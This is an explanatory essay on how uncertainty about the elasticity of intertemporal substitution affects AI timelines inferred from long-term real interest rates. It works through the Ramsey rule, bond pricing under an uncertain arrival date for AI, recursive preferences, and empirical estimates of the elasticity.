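# How uncertainty about the elasticity of intertemporal substitution affects AI timelines inferred from real interest rates

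## How a real interest rate is turned into an AI timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the economy or end human life. Most timelines come from surveys of researchers or from trends in computing power. Since 2023 some economists have tried inferring them from the interest rates governments pay to borrow for several decades. Those rates depend in part on how rich people expect to be and on whether they expect to be alive, so if investors thought AI would soon make people richer or kill them, the rates should be high.

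Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, followed in November, going through the theory model by model and adding survey data from 89 countries. Inferring a date from an interest rate requires knowing the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift their spending between years when the interest rate changes. Published estimates of it run from about zero to two, and over that range the same interest rate can fit very different timelines.

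### Real interest rates and inflation-linked bonds

A real interest rate is a nominal rate minus expected inflation, so it measures a lender's return in purchasing power rather than in dollars. If a bond pays 4% a year and investors expect prices to rise by 2.5%, the real rate is about 1.5%. Nobody can directly observe how much inflation investors expect, and estimates based on past inflation go wrong when inflation is changing fast. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when American inflation over the previous year was 3.7% but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. A real rate computed from past inflation would have been one percentage point too low.

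Inflation-linked bonds avoid most of this. The government raises the payments in step with a price index, so the bond's yield (the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it matures) is already a real rate. The US Treasury has sold such bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), since 1997. Their yields also include some compensation for the risk that real rates will change and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are small, which is reasonable when testing whether rates should be ten percentage points higher, but the distortions would matter for a difference of half a point.

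Only long-term yields are much use for inferring AI timelines. Over a year or two, the central bank strongly influences the real rate, and a high real rate slows growth. Over decades, prices and wages adjust, and expected growth affects the real rate instead. A yield also covers only the years until the bond matures, so a one-year rate gives almost no information about the 2030s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as evidence against human-level AI within twenty years, but the relevant figure is the 30-year rate of 1.6% in the same passage.

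### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

An extra $1,000 helps a household more in a poor year than in a rich one, so households try to even out their spending over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. Someone who expects a much higher income next year has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead next year, with no heirs to provide for, has no reason to save. If most people expect either outcome, lenders become scarce and borrowers plentiful, and the real rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

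Some evidence supports the part of this reasoning about death, but only for individuals. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues point to Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives. They also cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Nobody has shown a similar effect of extinction risk on market interest rates, and they found essentially no studies of it.

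### The Ramsey rule and the elasticity

Suppose a household earns $50,000 this year and will earn $50,000 next year. It is slightly impatient, and values wellbeing next year 1% less than the same wellbeing now. This 1% is its rate of time preference, ρ. If the real interest rate is also 1%, the interest exactly offsets the impatience, and the household spends $50,000 in each year.

If the real rate rises to 3%, saving becomes more attractive, so the household will spend a little less this year and a little more next year. The size of the shift depends on how willing the household is to accept unequal spending across years. The elasticity, ψ, measures that willingness as the number of percentage points by which planned consumption growth rises when the real rate rises by one point. With ψ = 1, the two-point rise makes the household plan for 2% growth in its spending, and it saves about $480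 this year. With ψ = 0.5, it plans for 1% growth and saves about $240. With ψ = 0.1, it plans for 0.2% growth and saves about $50.

For AI timelines, we ask the question in reverse. If the household knows that its income will rise by 2%, to $51,000, what real rate would make it content to spend each year's income in that year? The same question applies to the whole economy, because every borrower needs a lender and people cannot all consume next year's output early.

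A dollar saved costs the household a dollar of spending now and brings back 1 + r dollars next year. Each of those later dollars is worth less to it, for two reasons. Impatience takes off 1%. The household will also be 2% richer, and every 1% of extra consumption lowers the value of one more dollar by 1/ψ percent; at ψ = 0.5 that takes off another 4%. So the interest has to make up 5%. The condition that a saver gains nothing by shifting a little spending between two dates is the Euler equation, and its simplest case is the Ramsey rule:

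r = ρ + g/ψ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. When expected growth rises by one percentage point, the real rate rises by 1/ψ points. A low elasticity therefore means a large effect on rates, because a household that barely responds to interest rates needs a very high rate before it stops trying to borrow against its higher future income.

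Extinction risk raises ρ, because a yearly chance of dying is one more reason to discount next year. A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about two percentage points to the real rate, whatever the elasticity is.

The sources define σ in two different ways, which is easy to miss. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues write the rule as r = ρ + σg, where σ is the inverse of the elasticity. In the paper they write r = ρ + g/σ, where σ is the elasticity itself. The two formulas agree when σ = 1, but at σ = 2, with growth of 30% and ρ = 1%, the post's formula gives a real rate of 61% and the paper's gives 16%.

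### The argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as technology that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They divide it into two cases. Aligned transformative AI raises the growth of world output above 30% a year, a threshold they take from Tom Davidson, who calls such growth explosive. Unaligned AI causes human extinction. Many outcomes lie between these extremes. For example, an AI boom that raised growth to 8% would be the greatest in modern history but would fit neither definition.

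The paper's benchmark sets ψ = 1 and ρ = 1%. The Ramsey rule then gives a real rate of 3% when growth is 2%, and 31% when growth is 30%. In the paper's data, which cover several rich countries over up to four decades, real rates never went above 5%.

That calculation treats the growth rate as known. When growth is uncertain, people also save as a precaution, which lowers the real rate. For lognormal consumption growth with variance Var, the formula in the paper becomes r = ρ + g/ψ − Var/(2ψ²). In ordinary times, with ψ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.08 percentage points. If the prospect of AI raised the standard deviation to 15 points, the term would lower the rate by 4.5 points. So news about AI that raised expected growth could still lower the real rate if it also made growth uncertain enough.

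AI timelines are inferred from interest rates rather than share prices because share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction makes shares worthless, while growth may raise their value, so the same share price could reflect expected growth alone or expected growth combined with a risk of extinction. If dividends grow in line with consumption, a share of the whole economy costs 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, which the Ramsey rule makes equal to 1/(ρ + g(1/ψ − 1)). Faster growth then lowers share prices when the elasticity ψ is below 1 and raises them when it is above 1. Leaving precautionary saving aside, faster growth raises interest rates whatever the value of ψ, which affects only the size of the rise.

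Chow and colleagues compared the prediction of very high rates with actual market yields. The 30-year real yield in the United States was still below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over that year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to maturity turns £100 of purchasing power into about £30. Someone who expected to be far richer by then, or extinct, would have little reason to accept that return.

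They offered two readings of low real rates. The first is that timelines are long. Under the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the information available to traders, low rates mean that well-informed people with money at stake do not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, so others should expect long timelines too. The second is that the market is wrong, in which case anyone with better information can borrow cheaply now or bet that real rates will rise. They estimated that traders could make $1 trillion or more in the US Treasury market alone. They leaned towards the first reading but presented the argument as one model to weigh among several. Their evidence was a set of regressions of growth on real rates and a calculation of the rates that published AI forecasts would imply.

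Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent backer of the second reading, expects rates to rise once bond traders recognize the importance of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that a debate with Aschenbrenner, who has since founded a hedge fund, had inspired the original post. Halperin also conceded that markets are worse at pricing distant events, because a trader who bets on one has to tie up money for years and may run out before being proved right.

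Real rates have risen. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years is worth nearly 30% less at that yield than at 1.6%, so a bet against long bonds at the end of 2022 would have done well. Halperin attributes most of the rise to central banks fighting inflation, and still does not think the rate reflects anything like what people in San Francisco expect from AI. Borrowing has also contributed. In August 2026, Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Heavy borrowing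 to build data centers can push up rates even if no lender expects explosive growth, so a higher rate does not by itself imply a shorter timeline.

The paper has changed since 2023. Climateer Invest's blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) reprints the abstract of a December 2024 version. By then the title had narrowed from asset pricing to real interest rates, and the abstract no longer closed with a recommendation to monitor real rates to forecast timelines. The latest version dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi cite it in the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), attributing to it the familiar argument that faster growth and extinction risk both raise real rates, while greater uncertainty can lower them.

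### How much the elasticity changes the answer

Both readings assume that the Ramsey rule correctly translates beliefs into interest rates. If it does not, or if the elasticity used is wrong, investors may take AI quite seriously even when rates are low. The table gives r = ρ + g/ψ for ordinary and explosive growth, with ρ = 1%.

| Elasticity ψ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth | Rise, in points |
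| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 21% | 301% | 280 |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | 101% | 93 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 61% | 56 |
| 1 | 3% | 31% | 28 |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 21% | 19 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 |

(The rule is exact for continuously compounded rates. With yearly compounding the high entries are higher still: 71% instead of 61% at ψ = 0.5.)

In the column for 30% growth, the real rate is 16% even at ψ = 2, more than three times the highest that Chow and colleagues found in their data. If investors were sure that explosive growth was about to start, bond yields would show it at any elasticity in the table, and the dispute over ψ would make no practical difference.

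If investors give transformative AI only a modest chance, or expect it in twenty years, only a fraction of those 14 or 280 points would appear in today's yields. Growth might also accelerate by less. A rise from 2% to 5% a year adds 3/ψ points to the real rate, which is 6 points at ψ = 0.5 and only 1.5 at ψ = 2. By Halperin's estimate, long-term rates have moved about 3.5 points since the pandemic low, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. He said in the Mercatus Center interview that 5% growth would be hard to infer from interest rates.

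The column for 2% growth shows a different problem. At ψ = 0.1, the rule predicts a real rate of 21% even without AI, which no rich country has come close to. To match the 2.75% rate of March 2026, ρ would have to be about −17%, meaning that people care far more about next year than about this one. At ψ = 0.5 it would have to be −1.25%, and at ψ = 2 a more natural 1.75%. So when the elasticity changes, other terms in the equation have to change too.

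### The order of the steps

Anyone who wants to carry out the inference, or to judge someone else's, has to do the following:

1. Write the price of a bond for the case in which nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, since the Ramsey rule takes growth as given.
2. Choose an elasticity. The evidence comes from national consumption and asset returns, and from households' responses to taxes and mortgage terms. Published estimates also need a correction for journals' taste for significant results. One can instead try to skip ψ and estimate directly how rates respond to expected growth.
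3. Set time preference so that the equation, with the chosen elasticity, gives a believable real rate for a world without AI.
4. Solve for the arrival date that today's yields imply, and repeat for other elasticities.
5. Compare the yields that short and long timelines would produce, and see whether the gap is larger than the ordinary noise in bond markets.
6. Check the assumptions that have nothing to do with the size of ψ, such as whether the people who buy the bonds are the ones AI would make rich.

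## Writing the bond price when the arrival date is uncertain

The Ramsey rule needs a growth rate, but someone buying a 30-year bond can't know that rate if AI might arrive in year 3, in year 25 or never. At most, an investor can assign a probability to each date. The calculation therefore uses the Euler equation, from which the rule is derived, and prices the bond as a probability-weighted average over every possible arrival date.

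### The Euler equation for a bond

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a textbook chapter on asset pricing, applies the saver's condition to buying an asset. For a bond that costs P today and pays one unit of consumption in T years, the loss is P times marginal utility, which is the value of one more unit of consumption to a person at their present level of spending. The expected gain is marginal utility in year T, discounted for impatience. Setting the two equal gives:

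P · u′(C₀) = E[e^(−ρT) · u′(C_T)]

C₀ and C_T are consumption now and at maturity, u′ is marginal utility, and e^(−ρT) is the discount for T years of impatience at rate ρ. E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Constant-elasticity utility, the usual choice, sets u′(C) = C^(−1/ψ). When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to 71% of what it was at ψ = 2, to a half at ψ = 1 and to a quarter at ψ = 0.5. Putting this into the equation gives the bond's price:

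P = E[e^(−ρT) · (C_T/C₀)^(−1/ψ)]

The yield is −ln(P)/T. If consumption is certain to grow at g, the price is e^(−(ρ + g/ψ)T) and the yield is the Ramsey rate.

The equation takes the path of consumption as given. If good news about AI made people spend more immediately, C₀ would jump and consumption would grow less from there. Chow and colleagues multiply by δ, which they describe as the probability of death, but this is a misprint, because the equation only works if δ is the probability of survival.

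### Why uncertain growth lowers the rate

Suppose a household with ψ = 0.5 has equal chances of consuming 20% more or 20% less next year. An extra dollar will be worth 0.69 times what it is worth today if consumption rises and 1.56 times if it falls, an average of 1.13. The household will therefore pay 13% more for a bond than if its consumption were sure to stay level, even though its expected consumption is the same in both cases. This precautionary saving lowers the real rate.

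For lognormal growth, the precautionary term is Var/(2ψ²). Because the elasticity ψ is squared, halving it quadruples the effect of uncertainty on the rate but only doubles the effect of expected growth. In the formula for the rate, g is the average of the logarithm of growth, so a forecaster who starts from the growth of average consumption has to subtract a further Var/(2ψ), which is 2.25 percentage points when ψ = 0.5 and the standard deviation is 15 points.

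Uncertainty about growth lowers long-term yields much more when it concerns the permanent growth rate than when it concerns independent yearly shocks. Yearly shocks partly cancel out, so they lower a 30-year yield by no more than a one-year yield, while uncertainty about the permanent rate compounds. At ψ = 0.5, a standard deviation of one percentage point in the permanent rate lowers the 30-year yield by 0.6 points, thirty times the effect of yearly shocks of the same size. Andrews and Farboodi studied yields on American inflation-linked bonds around 30 releases of leading AI models. If the releases had made investors less sure about lasting growth, yields should have fallen more at longer maturities. Between 11 and 20 years, they found no such slope beyond what chance would produce.

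### Averaging over the arrival date

Suppose consumption grows at g0 until AI arrives and at g1 afterwards, and that AI has a constant hazard rate h, the annual rate at which it arrives if it has not already done so. The chance of no arrival within T years is e^(−hT). With h = 3%, the median wait is 23 years, and there is a 41% chance that a 30-year bond matures before AI arrives.

If AI arrives in year s, consumption grows at the faster rate for the remaining T − s years. At maturity people are richer than they would have been without AI by a factor of e^((g1 − g0)(T − s)), and the bond's payment is worth e^(−k(T − s)) as much to them, where

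k = (g1 − g0)/ψ

This k is the rise in the Ramsey rate, in percentage points, once AI arrives. If growth goes from 2% to 30%, k is 56 points at ψ = 0.5 and 14 points at ψ = 2.

Let Q be the bond's price divided by its price in a world where AI never comes. In worlds without an arrival the ratio is 1. The others have to be added up date by date:

Q = e^(−hT) + ∫₀ᵀ h·e^(−hs) · e^(−k(T − s)) ds

The integral has a simple solution:

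Q = [k·e^(−hT) − h·e^(−kT)] / (k − h)

The AI yield premium, the part of the yield due to the prospect of AI, is −ln(Q)/T. It goes on top of ρ + g0/ψ. (When k and h happen to be equal the formula becomes zero over zero, and the right value is Q = e^(−hT)·(1 + hT).)

At ψ = 1, h = 3% and 30% growth after arrival, the 41% of worlds without AI contribute 0.407 to Q, and the other 59% contribute only 0.049. Q is about 0.455 and the premium is 2.6 points.

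Possible AI arrival raises the 30-year bond's yield by 2.6 points at ψ = 1 and by 2.8 points at ψ = 0.5. Putting expected growth into the Ramsey rule overstates these increases, because the bond is worth most in the worlds where AI has not arrived, and these worlds dominate the average that determines its price. On average, AI would be present for about a third of the bond's life, so expected growth over the 30 years is 9.5 points higher than without AI. The rule would then raise the yield by 9.5 points at ψ = 1 and by 19 points at ψ = 0.5.

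The table gives the premium on a 30-year bond, in percentage points, with h = 3%.

| Elasticity ψ | Growth rises from 2% to 30% | Growth rises from 2% to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 2.65 |
| 0.3 | 2.89 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.82 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 2.42 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.47 |

### The ceiling on the premium

Every entry in the table is below 3, and no growth rate or elasticity would produce one above it, because at worst AI's arrival makes the bond's payment worthless to the holder. In that case, the bondholder is in the same position as someone lending to a company that has a 3% chance of going bankrupt each year and would repay nothing if it did. Both need 3 extra percentage points of yield to break even on average. In the formula, Q can never be below e^(−hT), so the premium can never be above h.

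The rates of 31% or 61% that the Ramsey rule gives for explosive growth therefore apply after the arrival. Before it, investors who put the yearly chance of arrival at 3% would add at most 3 percentage points to long yields, even if they expected growth of 1,000% afterward.

Extinction risk adds exactly h to the interest rate, as in the Ramsey rule, because only the e^(−hT) term remains. Andrews and Farboodi model a random date after which owning assets no longer matters to anyone, either because humanity is extinct or because everyone has all they could want. Bond prices are the same in both cases.

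They use the result to infer investors' beliefs from yields. Long-term real yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the average model release. If expected growth were the whole explanation, investors with an inverse elasticity of 2 must have cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If the chance of extinction or limitless abundance were the whole explanation, the annual chance must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. Only the first number depends on the elasticity.

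If a share m of arrivals ends in extinction and the rest in growth, the integral in Q is multiplied by 1 − m. In their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used ψ = 1 and a yearly chance of arrival that starts at 2% and climbs to 4%. The model's 30-year real rate was 2.8% without AI, 5.8% with AI and no chance of extinction, and 6.3% when every arrival meant extinction. The yearly chance of arrival averages about 3.3% over the 30 years, and adding that to 2.8%, with yearly compounding, gives 6.3%, so the rate in the extinction case equals the ceiling. Growth of 30% had already brought the rate close to that ceiling, so changing the odds of extinction from zero to certainty raised it by only half a point.

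With moderate acceleration, extinction risk can affect the premium far more. At ψ = 2 and h = 3%, a 15% chance that arrival leads to extinction raises the premium from 0.47 to 0.75 points.

In the same post, Chow and colleagues tested another kind of bad news by adding a 20% chance by 2053 that the economy permanently stops growing. This reduced the rise in the 30-year rate from about 3 percentage points to 2.1. Bonds are valuable to people in a stagnant world, so a fairly small chance of stagnation pulls the average bond price towards its value in that world.

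### When the elasticity drops out

Swapping h and k in the formula leaves Q unchanged, so the premium is capped by k as well as h, and on very long bonds it approaches the smaller of the two. The elasticity ψ affects only k. If k is many times larger than h, as it is with explosive growth, the premium is roughly h·(1 − 1/(kT)), and increasing k further adds almost nothing. If k is small, the premium is roughly h·k·T/2, which is inversely proportional to ψ.

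If a bond matures ten years after AI arrives, and growth has been 30% a year since then, its owners are twenty times richer than they were on the day of arrival. An extra dollar is worth as much to them as 22 cents was on that day if ψ = 2, 5 cents if ψ = 1, and a quarter of a cent if ψ = 0.5. Economists disagree a great deal about ψ, but in all three cases the payment has lost most of its value, and the yield depends mainly on how likely the owners are to be that rich.

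With growth of 5%, the owners are only 35% richer than they would have been without AI. The payment keeps 86% of its value at ψ = 2, 55% at ψ = 0.5 and 5% at ψ = 0.1. Investors hardly care whether AI arrives before the bond matures if ψ = 2, but if ψ = 0.1 they care almost as much as if it were going to kill them. This is why the right-hand column of the table falls by a factor of more than five from top to bottom, while the middle column falls by a quarter.

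The two regimes meet where k equals h, at ψ = (g1 − g0)/h. With h = 3%, this elasticity is about 9 for explosive growth, far above any serious estimate, and 1 for moderate acceleration, in the middle of the published range.

Shorter bonds are more sensitive to ψ because fewer years remain after an arrival for people to become rich. With explosive growth, the premium on a 10-year bond is 2.45 points at ψ = 0.5 and 1.33 at ψ = 2, while the premium on a 30-year bond is 2.82 and 2.22. Uncertainty about the elasticity therefore favors using the longest bond available, though a longer bond also averages over more years in which AI might arrive and is less informative about any one of them.

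### Separating risk aversion from the elasticity

The analysis so far has assumed that one number describes both how much a household dislikes variation in spending over time and how much it dislikes variation by chance. A household that will spend $40,000 this year and $60,000 next year faces the first kind of variation, while one that will toss a coin to decide between $40,000 and $60,000 faces the second. A person can strongly dislike risk and still be quite willing to postpone spending, but standard utility requires relative risk aversion, γ, to equal 1/ψ. Cochrane points out that this is a peculiarity of the function economists chose.

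Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, called the restriction "devoid of any theoretical rationale" and used preferences that drop it, known as recursive or Epstein-Zin preferences. Under these preferences, a household's wellbeing today depends on its consumption today and on the certain level of wellbeing next year that it would accept in place of the gamble it faces. The parameter γ determines that certain level, and ψ governs the trade-off between the two years. Setting γ = 1/ψ gives standard utility.

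Asset-pricing economists wanted to separate risk aversion from the elasticity because they were trying to explain the returns on shares. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned an average of 6.95% a year and safe assets 0.75%. Under standard utility, explaining that gap requires a risk aversion of 40 or 50, which forces the elasticity down to about 0.02 and makes the predicted safe rate far too high. Weil found that separating the parameters did not solve the problem. The gap depends almost entirely on γ, which still had to be very large. Weil's work also revealed a second puzzle, which is that the safe rate should be much higher if people are as reluctant to shift consumption over time as some estimates suggest. The Ramsey rule's 21% at ψ = 0.1 is a version of that puzzle. Later models explain high share returns with moderate risk aversion by setting γ above 1/ψ and adding small,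 long-lasting swings in growth.

The rate formula with lognormal growth that is independent from year to year becomes

r = ρ + g/ψ − ½·[γ + (γ − 1)/ψ]·Var

The growth term is the same as before. With ψ = 0.5, γ = 10 and a standard deviation of two points, uncertainty lowers the rate by 0.56 points, compared with 0.08 when γ is 2.

For AI the change is larger. Weil's model lets growth switch between states with fixed probabilities, and modeling AI takes only two states, before and after arrival. Suppose the arrival is as good as a permanent x-fold rise in consumption. When ψ = 1, the formula for Q is the same except that h·x^(1−γ) replaces h. With γ = 1, which is standard utility, nothing changes. With γ = 5 and an arrival as good as a permanent doubling of consumption, a 3% yearly chance of arrival affects bond prices as if it were 0.19%.

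For other elasticities two adjustments are necessary:

Q = e^(−h′T) + j·h·[e^(−h′T) − e^(−kT)]/(k − h′)

with j = x^(1/ψ − γ) and h′ = h·[1 − (γ − 1/ψ)(1 − x^(1−γ))/(γ − 1)]. At ψ = 0.5, ρ = 1%, h = 3% and explosive growth, the premium on a 30-year bond is 2.8 points if γ is 2, as standard utility requires. It drops to 0.75 points at γ = 5 and 0.33 at γ = 10. A very risk-averse household worries mostly about the worlds in which AI fails to come, since these are the ones where it is poor by comparison. A bond pays out in full there, so the household values it as insurance against disappointment, and it accepts a low yield.

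For good news, the premium still cannot exceed h as long as γ is above both 1 and 1/ψ. Weil thought most of the evidence suggested that people are moderately averse to risk and very averse to shifting consumption over time, which puts γ below 1/ψ. In that case the premium can exceed h. At ψ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, it is 4.2 points.

Chow and colleagues discuss recursive preferences briefly, citing a 2023 paper by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda for the result that the elasticity, suitably defined, still determines how growth and interest rates are related. That holds when people are certain about growth. But if explosive growth has a 3% chance of starting each year, risk aversion can matter more than ψ. A low long-term yield is then compatible with a sizeable chance of benign transformative AI. It is much harder to reconcile with a sizeable chance of extinction, which adds h to the yield regardless of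 γ.

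## Choosing an elasticity from national consumption and asset returns

With a 3% yearly chance that growth rises to 5%, the AI premium on a 30-year bond is 2.65 points at ψ = 0.1 and 0.61 at ψ = 1.5. Economists have used national data to defend both values. Those who compare consumption growth with interest rates tend to get estimates near 0.1, while those who build models to match share prices usually choose values near 1.5.

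### Regressing consumption growth on the real interest rate

Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives g = ψ(r − ρ). If people's patience stays the same, an economist can therefore take a country's history, regress growth on the rate and read the elasticity off the slope:

Δc = constant + ψ·r + error

Here Δc is the growth of consumption per head over a quarter or a year, and r is the real return on an asset over the same period. The error term contains whatever households did not plan. Yogo (2004), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution When Instruments Are Weak*, derives the same equation from recursive preferences, so the slope measures ψ even if risk aversion is not 1/ψ.

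A plain regression is biased because the rule relates the growth people planned to the rate they expected, while the statistics record actual growth and returns. Suppose oil prices jump and inflation is two percentage points higher than expected. The real return on a Treasury bill bought at the start of the quarter is then two points lower than its buyer expected, and households, now poorer, cut their spending. The regression attributes this fall in consumption growth to the lower return, although households had not planned it.

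The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that people knew before the period began. The economist first regresses the real return on, say, earlier inflation and earlier interest rates, and then regresses consumption growth on the predicted return. An oil shock in March can't have affected inflation the previous September, so the predicted return is free of the surprise. The instruments must be unrelated to the surprises and must also predict the variable they stand in for well. Most of the dispute over national estimates is about whether they predict it well.

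### American estimates, 1983 to 1989

Hansen and Singleton (1983) used monthly US data from 1959 to 1978. They assumed that consumption growth and asset returns were jointly lognormal, in which case the predictable part of a return must equal 1/ψ times the predictable part of consumption growth, plus a constant. They estimated 1/ψ by maximum likelihood. For the overall stock market, the estimates ranged from 0.32 to 1.25, which put ψ between 0.8 and 3.1. The standard errors were 0.65 to 0.83, so an estimate in the middle of that range was compatible with a 1/ψ of either 0 or 2.

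QuantEcon's recent lecture *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns*, named after the 1983 paper, repeats the exercise for the same years with public data. Stock returns again give a 1/ψ of 0.3 to 0.6, with large standard errors. One-month Treasury bills give 0.2 to 0.3 with a standard error of 0.06, which would imply an elasticity between 3 and 5. But the lecture also tests the fit of the Euler equation and decisively rejects it for Treasury bills, as in 1983. The equation passes for stocks, but this is weak support, because past data predict only 2% to 6% of the variation in monthly stock returns and the test therefore has very little power.

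In *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, Hall (1988) objected to using one period's consumption growth as an instrument for the next period's, as Hansen and Singleton had done. The same objection applies to the QuantEcon lecture. Consumption figures are averages over a month, a quarter or a year. If a household gets a raise in the middle of March and spends more from then on, March's average includes half of the increase and April's includes all of it. Growth from February to March and from March to April then contains the same surprise, so the earlier figure is not a valid instrument for the later one. Hall used only older instruments and corrected for the averaging, and the large elasticities disappeared.

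| Hall's data | Estimate of ψ | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly, 1959–78, invalid instruments | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Monthly, 1959–83, invalid instruments | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Monthly, 1959–83, corrected | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Quarterly, postwar, invalid instruments | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Quarterly, postwar, corrected | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Annual, 1924–40 and 1950–83 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Survey forecasts, Treasury bills | 0.35 | 0.34 |
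| Survey forecasts, shares | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The survey rows need no instruments because Hall had direct measures of expected returns. Every November, the journalist Joseph Livingston asked a panel of economists to forecast consumer prices and share prices for the following June, which gave Hall expected returns over 24 seven-month periods. These forecasts reflect the expectations of economists rather than households.

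Hall concluded that the elasticity may be zero and is probably not above 0.2. The table supports a low value more strongly than it supports an upper limit of 0.2. The 95% intervals for the corrected monthly and quarterly estimates extend to about 0.7 and 0.55. Only the estimates from annual data and from shares exclude an elasticity of 0.5, and the annual data include the Depression. Between 1931 and 1935, real rates were high because prices were falling, while consumption shrank slightly. American households in 1932 were probably not responding mainly to the return on Treasury bills. When Hall split the annual sample, the estimate was negative for the prewar years and positive for the postwar ones.

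Campbell and Mankiw (1989), in *Consumption, Income, and Interest Rates*, suggested that consumption may not respond to interest rates because some households simply spend what they earn. They regressed American consumption growth on income growth and the real interest rate, using instruments for both. A predictable 1% rise in income went with a rise of about 0.5% in consumption, as one would expect if these households received about half of all income. Even with income growth included, the real rate had almost no effect on consumption growth.

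Bond prices depend on the elasticity of people who save. If half of income goes to people who never save, a change in the interest rate affects only the consumption plans of those who receive the other half, so a national slope of 0.1 corresponds to a ψ of 0.2 among savers, which is still small.

### The reversed regression

One can also put the interest rate on the left:

r = constant + (1/ψ)·Δc + error

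This is the same equation divided through by ψ, so it should give the same answer, but the estimates conflict. Yogo quotes John Campbell's estimates from quarterly US data for 1947 to 1998. Regressing growth on the Treasury bill rate gave a 95% interval for ψ from −0.14 to 0.28. Regressing the bill rate on growth gave an interval for 1/ψ from −0.73 to 2.14. A positive 1/ψ below 2.14 means that ψ is above 0.47, so the two intervals have no value of ψ in common.

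For example, suppose the true ψ is 0.1, so 1/ψ is 10, and an economist has 100 quarters of data and four instruments. The expected real rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so planned consumption growth has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Actual growth also includes surprises with a standard deviation of two points.

Regressing consumption growth on the real interest rate works reasonably well because the rate varies a lot and past data predict it. The estimated elasticity is 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.2.

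In the reversed regression, the instruments have to predict consumption growth, which is almost unpredictable because planned growth has a variance of 0.01 (0.1 squared), while the surprises have a variance of 4. With 100 observations, even four columns of random numbers would explain about 4% of the variance of the surprises by chance, or 0.16. The predicted growth series therefore has a variance of about 0.17, of which only 0.01 is related to interest rates. The slope shrinks in the same proportion, from 10 to about 0.6. Someone who took that for 1/ψ would conclude that ψ is 1.7, seventeen times its true value. A single sample can easily give a slope well above or below 0.6, or a negative one.

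Instruments that predict this badly are called weak. Measurement error has a similar effect. Errors in the consumption figures only make the estimate less precise when consumption growth is on the left of the equation, but they flatten the slope when it is on the right. Errors in the real rate flatten the slope of the original regression. If half of the variance in the measured rate is error, a true elasticity of 0.4 is estimated as 0.2. Instruments can correct for temporary random errors but not lasting ones, such as the error from using the Treasury bill rate for households that are really choosing between a savings account and paying off a credit card. All of these problems push slopes towards zero, which makes the elasticity look low in the original regression and high in the reversed one.

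Yogo tested this explanation on quarterly data from eleven rich countries, mostly from 1970 to 1998. The instruments were the nominal interest rate, inflation, consumption growth and the ratio of dividends to share prices, all from two quarters earlier to avoid the problem with averages. Yogo measured their strength with the F-statistic, which is about 1 when the instruments predict no better than random numbers and should be above about 10 for ordinary two-stage estimates to be reliable. It was between 8.6 and 38 when the instruments were used to predict short-term real rates, but below 4 in every country when they were used to predict consumption growth, including 0.2 in France.

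Yogo also calculated intervals that stay valid when instruments are weak. To test an elasticity of 0.3, for example, he subtracts 0.3 times the real rate from consumption growth in every quarter. If 0.3 is right, only a constant and surprises are left, and the instruments, which are older variables, should not predict the surprises. If they do, 0.3 is rejected. The interval consists of all the values that are not rejected. Multiplying the equation by 1/ψ does not change the test, so the reversed regression can't give a different answer. If the instruments predict nothing, no value is rejected and the interval is infinite.

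| Country | ψ, from growth on rates | 1/ψ, from rates on growth | 95% interval for ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.06 | 0.68 | −0.19 to 0.22 |
| Australia | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.22 to 0.27 |
| Canada | −0.30 | −1.04 | −0.71 to 0.00 |
| France | −0.08 | −3.12 | −0.48 to 0.33 |
| Germany | −0.42 | −1.05 | −1.23 to 0.28 |
| Italy | −0.07 | −3.34 | −0.24 to 0.12 |
| Japan | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.56 to 0.45 |
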